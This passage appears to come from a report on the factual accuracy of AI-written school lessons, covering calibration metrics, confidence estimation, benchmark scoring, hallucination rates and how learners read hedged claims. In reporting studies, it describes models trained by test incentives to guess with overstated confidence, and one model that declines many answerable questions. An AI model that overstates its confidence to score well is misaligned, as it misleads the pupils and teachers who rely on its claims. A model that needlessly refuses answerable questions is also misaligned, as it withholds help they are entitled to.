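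A reasonable working range for an ordinary false sentence is 10% to 50%, with a middle estimate of about 30%. The bottom is above the van crash's 5%, and the top is slightly above the highest figure in the table, because pupils have more time to forget a correction. An arbitrary fact that a teacher corrects the next day probably belongs near 10%, and an error that pupils have revised from, or that matches an old misconception, near 50% or higher. The range is a judgement, since none of these experiments planted a false sentence in a real lesson, corrected it and tested the class at the end of term.

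It also applies only to pupils who receive the correction. Suppose 16 pupils in a class of 30 have adopted an error, which is close to the middle estimate for uptake. If all 16 hear a clear correction, the remaining influence is equivalent to about five pupils still holding the error, or between two and eight across the range. If five of the 16 are absent that day, the equivalent is about eight pupils. A pupil who learned the error from a private tutoring message may never hear a correction unless the company that runs the tutor finds the mistake and can trace who read it.

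## Measuring and training a model's calibration

Correcting an error usually doesn't remove all of its influence, so it is better to find a false claim before pupils read it. Few teachers have time to check every claim in a lesson, but a well-calibrated model could show them which to check first.

Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, define calibration formally. At every level of confidence c, the share of a model's claims that are true must also be c:

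P(claim is true | confidence is c) = c

No real model meets the definition exactly, so researchers measure how far a model falls short of it.

### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups claims into bands by confidence. In each band it takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of claims that are true, then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more claims:

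ECE = Σ (claims in band ÷ all claims) × |share true − average confidence|

Suppose a model writes 100 claims. It gives 80 of them 95% confidence, and 72 of those (90%) are true. It gives the other 20 claims 70% confidence, and 12 of those (60%) are true. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 5 and 10 percentage points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06.

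The Brier score, which doesn't use bands, is the average squared difference between the confidence in each claim and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false). At 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 for a true claim and 0.81 for a false one. Lower scores are better for both measures.

The table compares four invented models that each write 100 claims.

| Model | Confidence | True claims | ECE | Brier score |
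|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all 100 | 60 | 0 | 0.240 |
| B | 99% on all 100 | 90 | 0.09 | 0.098 |
| C | 90% on all 100 | 90 | 0 | 0.090 |
| D | 95% on 80, 70% on 20 | 76 of the 80, 14 of the 20 | 0 | 0.080 |

Model A is calibrated but inaccurate. Model B is right much more often but overconfident, since its stated confidence implies one error in 100 claims and it makes ten. Models C and D are equally accurate and both have an ECE of zero, but only D helps a teacher with limited time, because six of its ten errors are among its 20 lower-confidence claims. D also gets a better Brier score than C because it separates more reliable claims from less reliable ones, which ECE doesn't measure.

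ECE can also hide calibration errors that cancel out. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to every claim and writes equal numbers of claims about history and mathematics. If 80% of the history claims and 100% of the mathematics claims are right, its ECE is zero, but a school that uses it for history would see twice as many errors as the confidence implies. Calibration therefore needs to be tested separately for each subject.

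A low ECE doesn't show that a model is well calibrated when its confidence is close to 100%, as it needs to be for lesson material. Published textbooks probably get between 0.05% and 0.7% of claims wrong, so a model that matched them would have to be right more than 99% of the time. If a model gives 99.5% confidence to every claim and is right 98.5% of the time, it makes three times as many errors as its confidence implies, yet its ECE is 0.01. It also takes roughly 1,000 checked claims to tell a model that is right 99% of the time from one that is right 98% of the time.

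### How to get a confidence figure from a model

Language models don't normally state their confidence in each claim they write, so it has to be estimated. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) covers black-box methods, which need only the model's text, white-box methods, which need its internal probabilities, methods that ask another model to judge the answer, and methods that combine several scores. Confidence estimates commonly come from token probabilities, the model's own statement of how sure it is, or agreement between repeated answers. All three work better on short questions than on lessons.

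At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In a multiple-choice question, the probability it gives to "B" can serve as its confidence in that answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on such questions. The model was well calibrated after learning to imitate text, but less so after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good responses.

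In a lesson, token probabilities reflect both uncertainty about facts and choices of wording. The model might give "fell" a low probability in "the Berlin Wall fell in 1989" only because "came down" would do as well. Later tokens also depend on earlier ones. Once a model has wrongly written that the left ventricle has the thinner wall, it may give a high probability to a sentence saying that this side pumps less forcefully. A model that reasons at length before answering has the same problem, because its reasoning has nearly settled the answer before it writes it.

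Users can ask a model how sure it is even when its developer doesn't release token probabilities, but the results vary widely. Ulmer and colleagues tested five commercial models and found calibration errors of up to 44%. The models' wording was no more dependable. In some cases, phrases expressing certainty or doubt matched the correctness of the answers perfectly, but in others, more confident phrases went with less accurate answers.

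A single confidence figure for a whole lesson is also ambiguous. "95% confident" could mean that 95% of the claims are true or that there is a 95% chance that all of them are. In a lesson with 27 independent claims, the second meaning requires a probability of about 99.8% for each claim. Asking the model for a figure beside every claim removes the ambiguity, but it may then give nearly all of them the same round number.

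Asking a model the same question several times can reveal that it is guessing. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, three attempts gave three different dates, all wrong. If nine out of ten attempts had given the same date, that date would have been more credible, and 90% would have been a rough estimate of the model's confidence.

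Ten drafts of a lesson are hard to compare because they won't make the same claims. If only four drafts mention which ventricle has the thicker wall, the other six don't contradict them. One solution is to turn each claim into a question, such as "Which ventricle has the thicker wall?", and ask the model several times without showing it the lesson. Asking each question ten times for a lesson with 200 claims requires 2,000 answers.

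Agreement among a model's repeated answers is also an unreliable sign of accuracy when a mistake is widespread. A model that learned a common but incorrect definition of statistical significance from psychology textbooks could repeat it ten times out of ten.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, explain hallucination in two steps, one for each main stage of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They prove that this produces errors even if every sentence in the text is true, because writing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. The model's error rate when writing is at least roughly twice its error rate at telling them apart.

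A model can learn spelling from patterns that recur across many examples, but birthdays follow no such patterns. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after training on that text.

The proof applies only to models that closely imitate their training text, so it does not show that hallucination is inevitable. A model that always replied "I don't know", for example, would make no errors. The second stage of training could teach a model to decline to answer when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this.

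Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 30% chance of naming the right founding date for a town's mill. A guess earns 0.3 points on average and declining earns zero, so guessing scores better, as it does at any confidence above zero. Developers who tune their models to score well on these tests will tend to produce models that guess.

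Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, but its grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Web search reduces the number of guesses, but guessing still scores better than saying "I don't know" whenever the search finds nothing useful.

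The argument about incentives is mathematically sound, but how much guessing it explains depends on how closely developers train for these tests. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) criticises four other benchmarks for the same reason, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It notes that changing a benchmark's scoring affects training only if developers also use the benchmark as training data, as some do with GSM8K. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), training on human ratings also encourages guessing, because it rewards confident answers whether or not they are right. Changing how tests are scored would not remove that reward.

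### How large the penalty should be

A test can discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. A model with a probability p of being right earns, on average:

p − (1 − p)k

At the threshold, where p = t, answering should earn the same as declining:

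t − (1 − t)k = 0, so k = t ÷ (1 − t)

With that penalty, answering earns more than declining if p is above t and less if p is below it.

| Answer only above | Points lost for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

Some school exams have used the same principle. The American SAT used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question, which made a blind guess worth nothing on average. A lesson-writing standard would need a much higher threshold. If a calibrated model includes only claims it is at least 99% sure of, at most 1% of them will be false on average, and even 1% is slightly above the textbook range.

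Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and the penalty in each question's instructions. A tester can then run the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model answers fewer questions and gets fewer wrong as the threshold rises. They call this behavioural calibration. This approach suits lessons because the model doesn't have to give a numerical confidence for each claim. A tester could request the same lesson at thresholds of 90% and 99% and count the errors in each version.

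Counting what the model left out is harder. *REIN* (2026), which describes a method for training models to abstain, counts a response as declining only if the final answer is an explicit "I don't know". A lesson usually has no such answer, because the model leaves out claims it is unsure of. The tester therefore needs a list of points the lesson should cover, because without one a very short lesson would get a perfect score.

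### Training models to be calibrated

Ulmer and colleagues trace much of the work on stated confidence to two papers from 2022. In one, Lin and colleagues asked a model to state its confidence as a percentage, then trained it to give better-calibrated percentages. In the other, Mielke and colleagues used a separate program to predict a model's confidence, then used that prediction to guide how confidently the model worded its answer.

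Developers can also make calibration part of the reward in reinforcement learning. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, address how to train models to reason about their uncertainty by replacing right-or-wrong rewards. The Brier score is a natural choice for such a reward because a model gets its best average score by reporting its real chance of being right. If that chance is p and the model states q, its average Brier score is:

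p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on q, and it is smallest when q equals p.

If a model earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus its Brier score, its average reward is p² − (q − p)², where p is its chance of being right and q is the confidence it states. A model with a 60% chance of being right averages 0.36 if it states 60% and 0.20 if it states 100%. A reward for correctness alone would average 0.60 in both cases, so it would not discourage the overstatement. The combined reward also rises with p when the model is calibrated, so training still favours better answers.

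This approach would be harder to use for lesson writing than for quiz questions. The trainer needs to know which claims are true. A program can often check arithmetic, but a person may have to look up historical claims. Rewarding each claim also encourages padding, because a model could earn points by adding statements nobody doubts, such as "California exists". A trainer could prevent this by rewarding only claims the lesson needs. Calibration learned from short questions may not carry over to lessons, so it needs testing on lessons.

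### Results on tests that penalise wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of the best-known tests of this kind. The original version had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and the humanities. Models have to answer from memory. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and declining scores zero, so by the formula above, answering raises the expected score whenever a model's confidence is over 50%. Overall scores range from −100 to 100. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) calls the same kind of measure "effective reliability".

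Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero when the benchmark launched in November 2025. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Gemini 3 Pro overtook it soon afterwards despite a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. On this test, the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, which also include those it declined to answer or answered only partly.

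Scores have risen a long way since then. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a harder version of 3,000 questions, described in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. On its high setting, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46, although Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly of the three (68%). Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, and Gemini 4 Argon's was 4%. The change in questions could hardly explain a fall in hallucination rate from 88% to 4% between Google's models. Developers can evidently train a model to guess much less, even if they don't publish how.

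Newer models don't always guess less, however. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* (The Decoder) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than its predecessor, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 got 67.2% of answers right on the original questions, against 65.4% for Claude Fable 5. But its hallucination rate was also higher, at 72.6% against 63.6%, and the two models had the same overall score.

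Hallucination rates are easy to misread. On the newer questions, Fable 5.1's results imply that it gets 68% right and 22% wrong (68 − 46), and declines or partly answers the other 10%. Its hallucination rate is about 69% because wrong answers make up 22 of the 32 percentage points it doesn't get right. Yet of the answers that are either right or wrong, only about 24% are wrong (22 ÷ 90). If it answered the remaining 10% correctly and still got the same 22% wrong, its hallucination rate would rise to 100%.

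Which model scores highest depends on the size of the penalty. Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it gets about 58.6% of questions right and 4.6% wrong.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 9 | −130 | 17 |

The ranking changes at a penalty of about 0.54 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 35%. The last row only rescores the existing answers, and the models might answer differently if their instructions set a penalty of 9. Still, a school that cares much more about avoiding false statements than about coverage could reasonably prefer Gemini 4 Carbon, although it answers fewer questions correctly.

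A model can also decline too often. The *Know2Guess* benchmark (2026) included several small open models. Of these, Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have declined, but also 36% of those it should have answered. A model like this would make few false statements in a lesson but leave large gaps. Llama-3-8B declined only 11% of the questions it should have declined. Qwen3.5-9B had a better balance, declining 92% of the questions it should have declined and only 6% of those it should have answered.

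Scoring has moved somewhat towards what Kalai and colleagues wanted. Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models now gives a 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. These tests are still a poor guide to the error rate of a lesson, because their questions are much harder than most school material and a model that writes lessons can search the web.

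### A lesson with 200 claims

Suppose a model writes a lesson containing 200 claims and gives 180 of them 99% confidence and the other 20 claims 80%. If it is well calibrated, the expected number of errors is:

- 180 × 0.01 = 1.8 among the claims at 99%
- 20 × 0.20 = 4 among the claims at 80%

A teacher who looks up only the 20 less certain claims would check a tenth of the lesson, and those claims contain 4 of the 5.8 expected errors, or about 69%. A random tenth would contain 10% of the expected errors. If the teacher fixes every error among the 20, which is optimistic, the lesson's error rate falls from 2.9% to 0.9%.

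That is a large gain for little work, but 0.9% is still above the textbook range. If errors are independent, the 180 unchecked claims also have an 84% chance of containing at least one error. The teacher could delete the 20 doubtful claims instead of looking them up, but about 16 of them are true and the lesson may need some of those.

The gain shrinks quickly if the model is overconfident about the claims it presents as nearly certain. In this table, the 20 less certain claims are still right 80% of the time.

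| Actual accuracy of the 180 claims at 99% | Errors among the 180 | Share of all errors reached | Error rate after review | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.8 | 69% | 0.9% | 0 |
| 98% | 3.6 | 53% | 1.8% | 0.009 |
| 97% | 5.4 | 43% | 2.7% | 0.018 |
| 95% | 9 | 31% | 4.5% | 0.036 |
| 80% | 36 | 10% | 18% | 0.171 |

At 97%, the teacher does the same work but leaves three times as many errors in the lesson, although the ECE is still below 0.02. In the last row, the 99% claims are no more reliable than the others, so using the confidence figures to choose which claims to check is no better than choosing at random.

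Overconfidence about the 20 doubtful claims does less damage, because the teacher looks them up anyway. If only 60% of them were true, they would contain eight errors instead of four, but the teacher would check all eight. The 1.8 errors among the other 180 claims would still stay in the lesson.

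## Honest simplification and wording uncertainty for learners

A lesson can contain false sentences even if its writer has made no mistakes, because a text for beginners has to leave things out. Physics teachers tell 12-year-olds that electrons orbit the nucleus, and mathematics teachers tell them that negative numbers have no square root. Both know that pupils will learn otherwise in a later course. A model that writes lessons has to make the same choices. It also needs a way to word the claims it is unsure of, since pupils can't see how confident it is in each sentence.

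### Declared simplifications, undeclared ones and falsehoods

Electrons don't follow paths around the nucleus as planets do around the Sun. Quantum mechanics gives only the probability of finding an electron in a particular place. Negative numbers have square roots if complex numbers are allowed. Mathematicians define the number i by i² = −1, so 3i is a square root of −9.

| | Electrons | Square roots |
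|---|---|---|
| Declared simplification | "One useful picture shows electrons circling the nucleus like planets. Real electrons don't follow paths, but the picture helps us count them." | "No number on the number line gives a negative number when you multiply it by itself." |
| Undeclared simplification | "Electrons orbit the nucleus like planets." | "Negative numbers have no square root." |
| Falsehood | "Gravity holds the electrons in orbit." | "The square root of −9 is −3." |

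The sentences in the bottom row are wrong even within the simple picture. Electric attraction holds the electrons, and −3 times −3 is 9.

Undeclared simplifications count as factual errors, because the definition exempts only declared ones. A pupil who has never heard of complex numbers can't know that "number" is being used to mean only a number on the number line. Some teachers will find this rule harsh and might argue that the meaning is obvious in a class that has met no other numbers, but they recognize the restriction because they already know about complex numbers.

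A checker should still record undeclared simplifications separately from errors such as wrong dates. A few extra words are usually enough to fix a simplification, and reviewers disagree more about simplifications than about errors, as when one objects that light doesn't really "bounce".

### Useful falsehoods and negligent ones

In *True Enough* (2017), the philosopher Catherine Elgin holds that people can understand a subject through a body of ideas that includes some falsehoods. She defends what she calls felicitous falsehoods, which are representations that serve their purpose despite being inaccurate. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that don't attract each other. No real gas is like that, but many gases behave almost as if they were, and the false assumptions leave out details that make little difference.

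Elgin applies the same reasoning to children. A child may believe that people descended from apes, when a fuller account is that people and today's other apes share an ancestor. Elgin thinks this child understands something about evolution and is on the way to a better account.

One reply is that the child's understanding comes only from the true part of the belief (that species change and are related). A more important difficulty for lessons is that a pupil who reads that electrons orbit the nucleus doesn't know that this is a simplification or where it fails, whereas a physicist who uses the ideal gas law knows that it is an idealisation and roughly where it fails. Elgin's argument is therefore stronger for declared simplifications. To defend an undeclared one, a writer would also have to show that pupils will give it up easily later, and the research on how errors persist makes that doubtful.

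Evans and colleagues are less tolerant of falsehoods from AI. In *Truthful AI* (2021), they want AI systems to be truthful in a broad sense, but they propose that institutions enforce a narrower standard of avoiding negligent falsehoods. A negligent falsehood is a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this, regardless of intent. They prefer a narrow standard because developers can't follow a vague one, and outsiders can't tell when somebody has broken it.

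Negligence is a useful idea for judging errors in lessons. A model that repeats the wrong definition of statistical significance found in most psychology textbooks is negligent, because the correct definition is easy to find. Giving a date that historians revised last week might be excusable. If a checker read "Electrons orbit the nucleus like planets" literally, that sentence would also count as negligent, since any current model can explain why it is false.

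The standard has two gaps when applied to lessons. It doesn't set a maximum acceptable risk of error, and a 1% risk per claim that is tolerable in a chat would produce about two errors in a lesson of 200 claims. It also covers only what a text states, so it would allow the civics passage on the Fifteenth Amendment, which misleads pupils about who could vote even though every sentence is true.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

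Two leading developers publish documents describing how their models should behave, and both cover omissions. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models not to mislead users, developers or third parties. This ruled out untrue statements, including white lies, and deliberately withholding information that would "materially change" a user's understanding of the truth.

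Only an explicit instruction could override the rule, so a request for a text suited to eight-year-olds would not permit a false sentence. The rule would protect the pupils who read the text because they would be third parties, even though their teacher made the request.

Every simplification leaves something out, so the word "materially" matters a great deal. Omitting the Earth's slight bulge at the equator changes very little, whereas omitting how Southern states kept Black citizens from voting gives learners a fundamentally different account of the history.

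OpenAI gave the example of a user who wants made-up statistics for a satirical article. It doesn't count providing them as lying, because the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. Pupils expect a worksheet to be true. A teacher can still ask for a wrong solution for pupils to correct, but the solution has to be labelled as wrong on the worksheet.

On uncertainty, OpenAI's rule of thumb was that a model should express doubt when this would or should affect what the user does. It ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst:

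1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

The order is sensible, and England's official standards for AI in schools also object to unjustified confidence. But an order alone doesn't settle when a model should hedge. Suppose that giving no answer scores 0, a hedged answer scores 1 if right and −1 if wrong, and a confident answer scores 2 if right and −k if wrong. If p is the chance of being right, the average scores are:

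Confident answer: 2p − k(1 − p)

Hedged answer: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

A confident answer scores higher than a hedged one when p, the probability that the answer is right, is above 1 − 1/k, where k is how many times as bad a confident error is as a hedged one. If the five scores are evenly spaced, k is 2 and the confident answer scores higher above 50%. Hedging also scores higher than not answering only above 50%, so a model would never gain by hedging. For plain statements to score higher only above 99%, a lesson writer would have to treat a confident error as 100 times as bad as a hedged one. OpenAI's ranking is compatible with either value of k.

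OpenAI has revised the Spec since then, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganises the guidance around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI explains that value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

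Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice, but chose the rule against lying as one of the parts to discuss. The 2025 wording is probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's approach.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is at least as strict. It rules out telling white lies and deliberately creating false impressions through true statements or selective framing. Under it, Claude should express neither more nor less confidence than it has. Answering within a framework does not count as dishonest if the context makes the framework clear, so a model can explain what a tarot card means without endorsing tarot. By the same reasoning, it can say that −9 has no square root in a chapter headed "Real numbers", provided that pupils know what the heading means.

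These documents describe aims, and OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that, on 596 prompts based on an earlier version, GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The prompts covered the entire Spec, including matters such as keeping to a required format, and another model graded the responses. The failure rates therefore don't measure dishonesty, and they are even weaker evidence about honesty in lessons.

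### A criterion for simplifications

Elgin's defence and the developers' rules suggest that a simplification is acceptable if it is true within a scope that the text states and pupils will not have to unlearn it later. Unlearning means giving up a belief, not adding detail to it or learning where it stops applying.

Five examples show where the criterion works and where it strains.

| What the text teaches | True within its stated scope? | Must pupils unlearn something? | Possible repair |
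|---|---|---|---|
| No number on the number line has a negative square. | Yes | No | None needed |
| The Earth is a ball. | No, it is slightly flattened | No | "The Earth is almost a ball." |
| For whole numbers above 1, multiplying makes a number bigger. | Yes | Often, when they reach fractions | Add that half of 6 is only 3. |
| In one picture of the atom, electrons circle the nucleus. | Yes, as a description of the picture | Sometimes | Compare it with the modern picture. |
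| The Fifteenth Amendment barred states from denying the vote on grounds of race. | Yes | Yes, if they conclude that Black citizens could vote freely | Add what the states did next. |

The square-root sentence passes because complex numbers don't contradict it. They lie off the number line, so a pupil who meets them at 17 can keep the old sentence and add to it.

Multiplication is a harder case because a nine-year-old who has worked only with whole numbers may remember "multiplying makes things bigger" and forget which numbers it applies to, even if the text states this correctly. Adding a counterexample, such as half of 6 being 3, probably prevents the mistake better than stating the condition alone, since the example is easier to remember. If the class isn't ready for fractions, the writer can leave out the general rule and keep the exercises.

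Physics teachers have long argued about how to teach the atom, and some want to drop the orbit picture because students cling to it. In 2008 McKagan, Perkins and Wieman tested this in university physics courses. Many students kept an orbit-like view of the atom when the course made too few connections between the old model and the modern one, but most described atoms in the modern way when the course compared the models closely. This suggests that labelling the orbits as "a model" is not enough, and that students need to see where the picture fails.

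University students are a favourable case, however. For 11-year-olds, a vaguer sentence may be better, such as "An atom has a tiny nucleus with electrons around it." It leaves out how electrons move, and no later course will contradict it. Writers often use a vivid but false sentence when a plain, true one would work just as well.

The test of unlearning is harder to apply because it depends on what pupils infer and what they will study later. A checker can make it more concrete by writing down the conclusion a typical pupil would draw and comparing it with the next stage's textbook. A model could draft these comparisons if it had the textbooks for both stages. Reviewers would still disagree about some cases and would need to record their reasons.

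The criterion is also sometimes too strict. A 40-word museum label has no room for scope notes, and a six-year-old won't follow them. In those cases the note can go to the teacher, who can use it to answer a child who asks whether birds are dinosaurs.

### Warnings that cover everything

Many AI products attach the same warning to all their output, such as a line under the chat box saying that the system can make mistakes. This is true, but it doesn't help a pupil find the mistake. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, shows why:

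odds that a claim is false after seeing the mark = odds before × P(mark | false) ÷ P(mark | true)

If every claim has the mark, both probabilities are 1 and the odds stay the same. A general warning can still teach a newcomer that the system makes errors, but it adds nothing after the first reading.

A selective mark does much better. In the calibrated model's 200-claim lesson, marking the 20 less certain claims would cover 69% of the expected errors but only 8% of the true claims, a ratio of about 8.4. A marked claim would have a 20% chance of being false, compared with 2.9% for the average claim in the lesson.

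Nagashima and colleagues tested a general warning in a Tokyo secondary school in autumn 2025. Pupils aged 12 and 13 practised solving pairs of linear equations with a tutoring program in which a cartoon fox called Maddox gave hints. A pop-up message appeared three times. Some pupils saw a warning that Maddox could make mistakes, so they should read thoughtfully and think critically. The others saw only a reminder to read Maddox's messages carefully. Maddox made no mistakes, because the researchers had programmed every hint in advance.

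Among the 252 pupils in the analysis, those who got the warning asked for an average of 1.09 hints per step, 45% more than the 0.75 for the others. They made about as many errors (0.49 per step against 0.46) and took about as long. The researchers had planned to measure learning with tests before and after, but they did not report the results because class cancellations kept many pupils from taking the second test.

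The rise in hint requests may be due to chance. Its p-value was 0.02, and a common correction for testing three outcomes would require a value below about 0.017. Only 12 pupils per class, at most 84 in total, were assigned to the warning. The warning also told pupils to think critically, so its effect can't be attributed entirely to learning that Maddox was fallible.

If the effect is real, it is odd. A pupil who doubts a tutor has good reason to check a textbook or substitute the answer back into the equations, but these pupils asked the same tutor for more hints. The researchers suggest that they wanted clarification or had become less sure of their own work. Some pupils also click through hints to get to the answer, so a higher hint count may not mean more careful checking. With a tutor that did make mistakes, extra hints might reveal a contradiction or expose the pupil to more errors.

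In a 2026 follow-up to their study of the statistics chatbot with planted errors, Li and colleagues had one version of a new chatbot express uncertainty in every reply. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on what they learned were mixed. The researchers concluded that the expressions of uncertainty needed to be more credible, and that learners who stop relying on a chatbot need help to stay engaged with the material.

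A calculation shows how both results can occur together. Suppose 95 of a chatbot's 100 replies are right, and constant hedging cuts the share of replies learners accept from 90% to 70%, for right and wrong replies alike.

| | Without hedging | With hedging | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong replies accepted | 4.5 | 3.5 | −1 |
| Right replies accepted | 85.5 | 66.5 | −19 |

If a chatbot is right 95% of the time and learners reject every reply because it is hedged, they lose 19 correct explanations for each error they avoid. If it were right 99% of the time, they would lose 99. The tradeoff from constant hedging therefore gets worse as models improve, unless learners who reject a reply find the answer elsewhere.

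Learners who used the version with shorter replies were better at catching faulty logic, perhaps because they could see the whole argument at once, but they did not consult other resources more often. A learner can find faulty logic by reading the reply, but shortening the reply doesn't make a wrong date easier to notice. Shorter explanations are therefore an easy way to improve worked solutions and proofs, but they probably do little to help learners catch factual errors.

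### How people read "possible" and "likely"

Hedging only some claims avoids the problem of constant hedging, but readers still have to understand the hedge. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people took "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance, with an average of 42%. If a worksheet says "it is possible that Shakespeare wrote this scene", one pupil may conclude that he almost certainly did and another that he probably didn't.

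People also read the same probability word as a higher chance when the event is common or when its consequences are serious. For example, they took "possible" to mean a higher chance when a doctor was talking about deafness than about insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common.

Models and people may also mean different things by words like "likely". USC Viterbi's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026) summarises research by Mayank Kejriwal in which chatbots used "likely" to mean 80% and people took it to mean 65%. A reader would then take the chance of error to be 35% when the model's estimate was 20%, so even a perfectly calibrated model could leave its readers with the wrong degree of doubt.

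Numbers avoid some of this confusion but cause other problems. Ulmer and colleagues warn that a figure from a machine can suggest precision that isn't there, and that people who struggle with numbers may misread it. OpenAI's 2025 Spec gave advice that suits lessons well. It told models to avoid percentages unless someone asked for them, and it recommended round numbers and ranges for uncertain quantities. For the number of extinct species of large animals, "over 100" or "100–150" was acceptable, and "127" was a violation.

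Pairing a probability word with a number may work better than using either alone. In 2009 Budescu and colleagues studied how people read climate reports in which terms such as "very likely" have official definitions. Readers interpreted the terms as closer to even odds than their official meanings, and printing the number range beside each term brought readers' interpretations closer to the definitions.

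Words like "likely" and "probably" don't suit claims that are as accurate as a textbook needs. If a model is 99% sure of a date, "likely" greatly understates its confidence. "The Berlin Wall probably fell in 1989" also implies that historians aren't sure, when only the model is unsure. The writer should settle such doubts by looking the fact up before the lesson reaches a pupil. If nobody can settle the doubt, the text can leave the claim out.

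### Young children and hesitant speakers

Children pay attention to hesitation from an early age. Sabbagh and Baldwin found in 2001 that three- and four-year-olds learned a new word better from a speaker who seemed to know what it meant than from one who claimed not to know. Hedging can therefore make a young child less likely to learn a claim, whether it is true or false.

Learning to reward a speaker for hedging in the right places takes longer. Ulmer and colleagues describe research in which confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility once they proved wrong, while speakers who had hedged kept more trust. Tenney and colleagues reported in 2011 that adults marked down informants whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, but five- and six-year-olds did not. The children considered confidence and accuracy separately. Adults also became worse at combining the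 two when they had to do a second task at the same time.

A six-year-old may therefore give a tutor little credit for being well calibrated, and could prefer one that is always confident. Older pupils presumably do better, although a pupil working on an algebra problem has to judge the tutor at the same time. These experiments used human speakers, often in short games, so they are only suggestive about software. Still, they support resolving doubts before young children see the text instead of relying on the children to interpret them.

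### Marks, scope notes and open questions

Three kinds of uncertainty signal can replace a general warning: marks on individual claims, notes on scope, and wording that separates settled matters from disputed ones. An invented passage for 12-year-olds uses the last two:

> About 66 million years ago a large asteroid struck the Earth, and the dinosaurs died out. (In this lesson, "dinosaurs" leaves out birds, which descend from one group of dinosaurs.) Scientists agree that the asteroid did enormous damage, but they still disagree about how much volcanic eruptions in India contributed to the extinction.

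Suppose the model's draft also gave the crater's width as 180 kilometres, marked as low-confidence. That mark belongs in the teacher's copy, because the teacher can look the figure up in a minute and either remove the mark or change the number. A pupil who saw the mark could do little except distrust the sentence.

Marking some claims may also make readers trust the others too much. Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that putting warnings on some false headlines made people rate the unmarked false headlines as more accurate. In the lesson with 200 claims, the 180 unmarked claims would still contain about 1.8 errors. A teacher's copy should therefore include the expected number of errors among unmarked claims, if the developer has measured it.

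Scope notes suit pupils because they are about the subject and stay true however confident the model is. Too many would obscure the lesson, so writers should save them for simplifications that a later course will contradict. The note about birds takes 14 words and keeps pupils from wrongly learning that no dinosaurs have living descendants. A note explaining that "about 66 million years" is rounded is unnecessary because "about" already shows that.

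Teaching a subject accurately includes telling pupils what experts dispute. Hedging is most informative on these points, because the teacher can't resolve the doubt by checking. The wording should name the point in dispute. For example, "Scientists are not sure what happened to the dinosaurs" leaves out everything scientists agree on.

A model might present one historian's theory as fact, or treat a settled question as open because people argue about it online. OpenAI's 2025 Spec warned against "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists. A checker can test for both errors by asking who disagrees and what evidence they have. If only a group of websites disputes a finding in a lesson on vaccines, the lesson should state the finding plainly.

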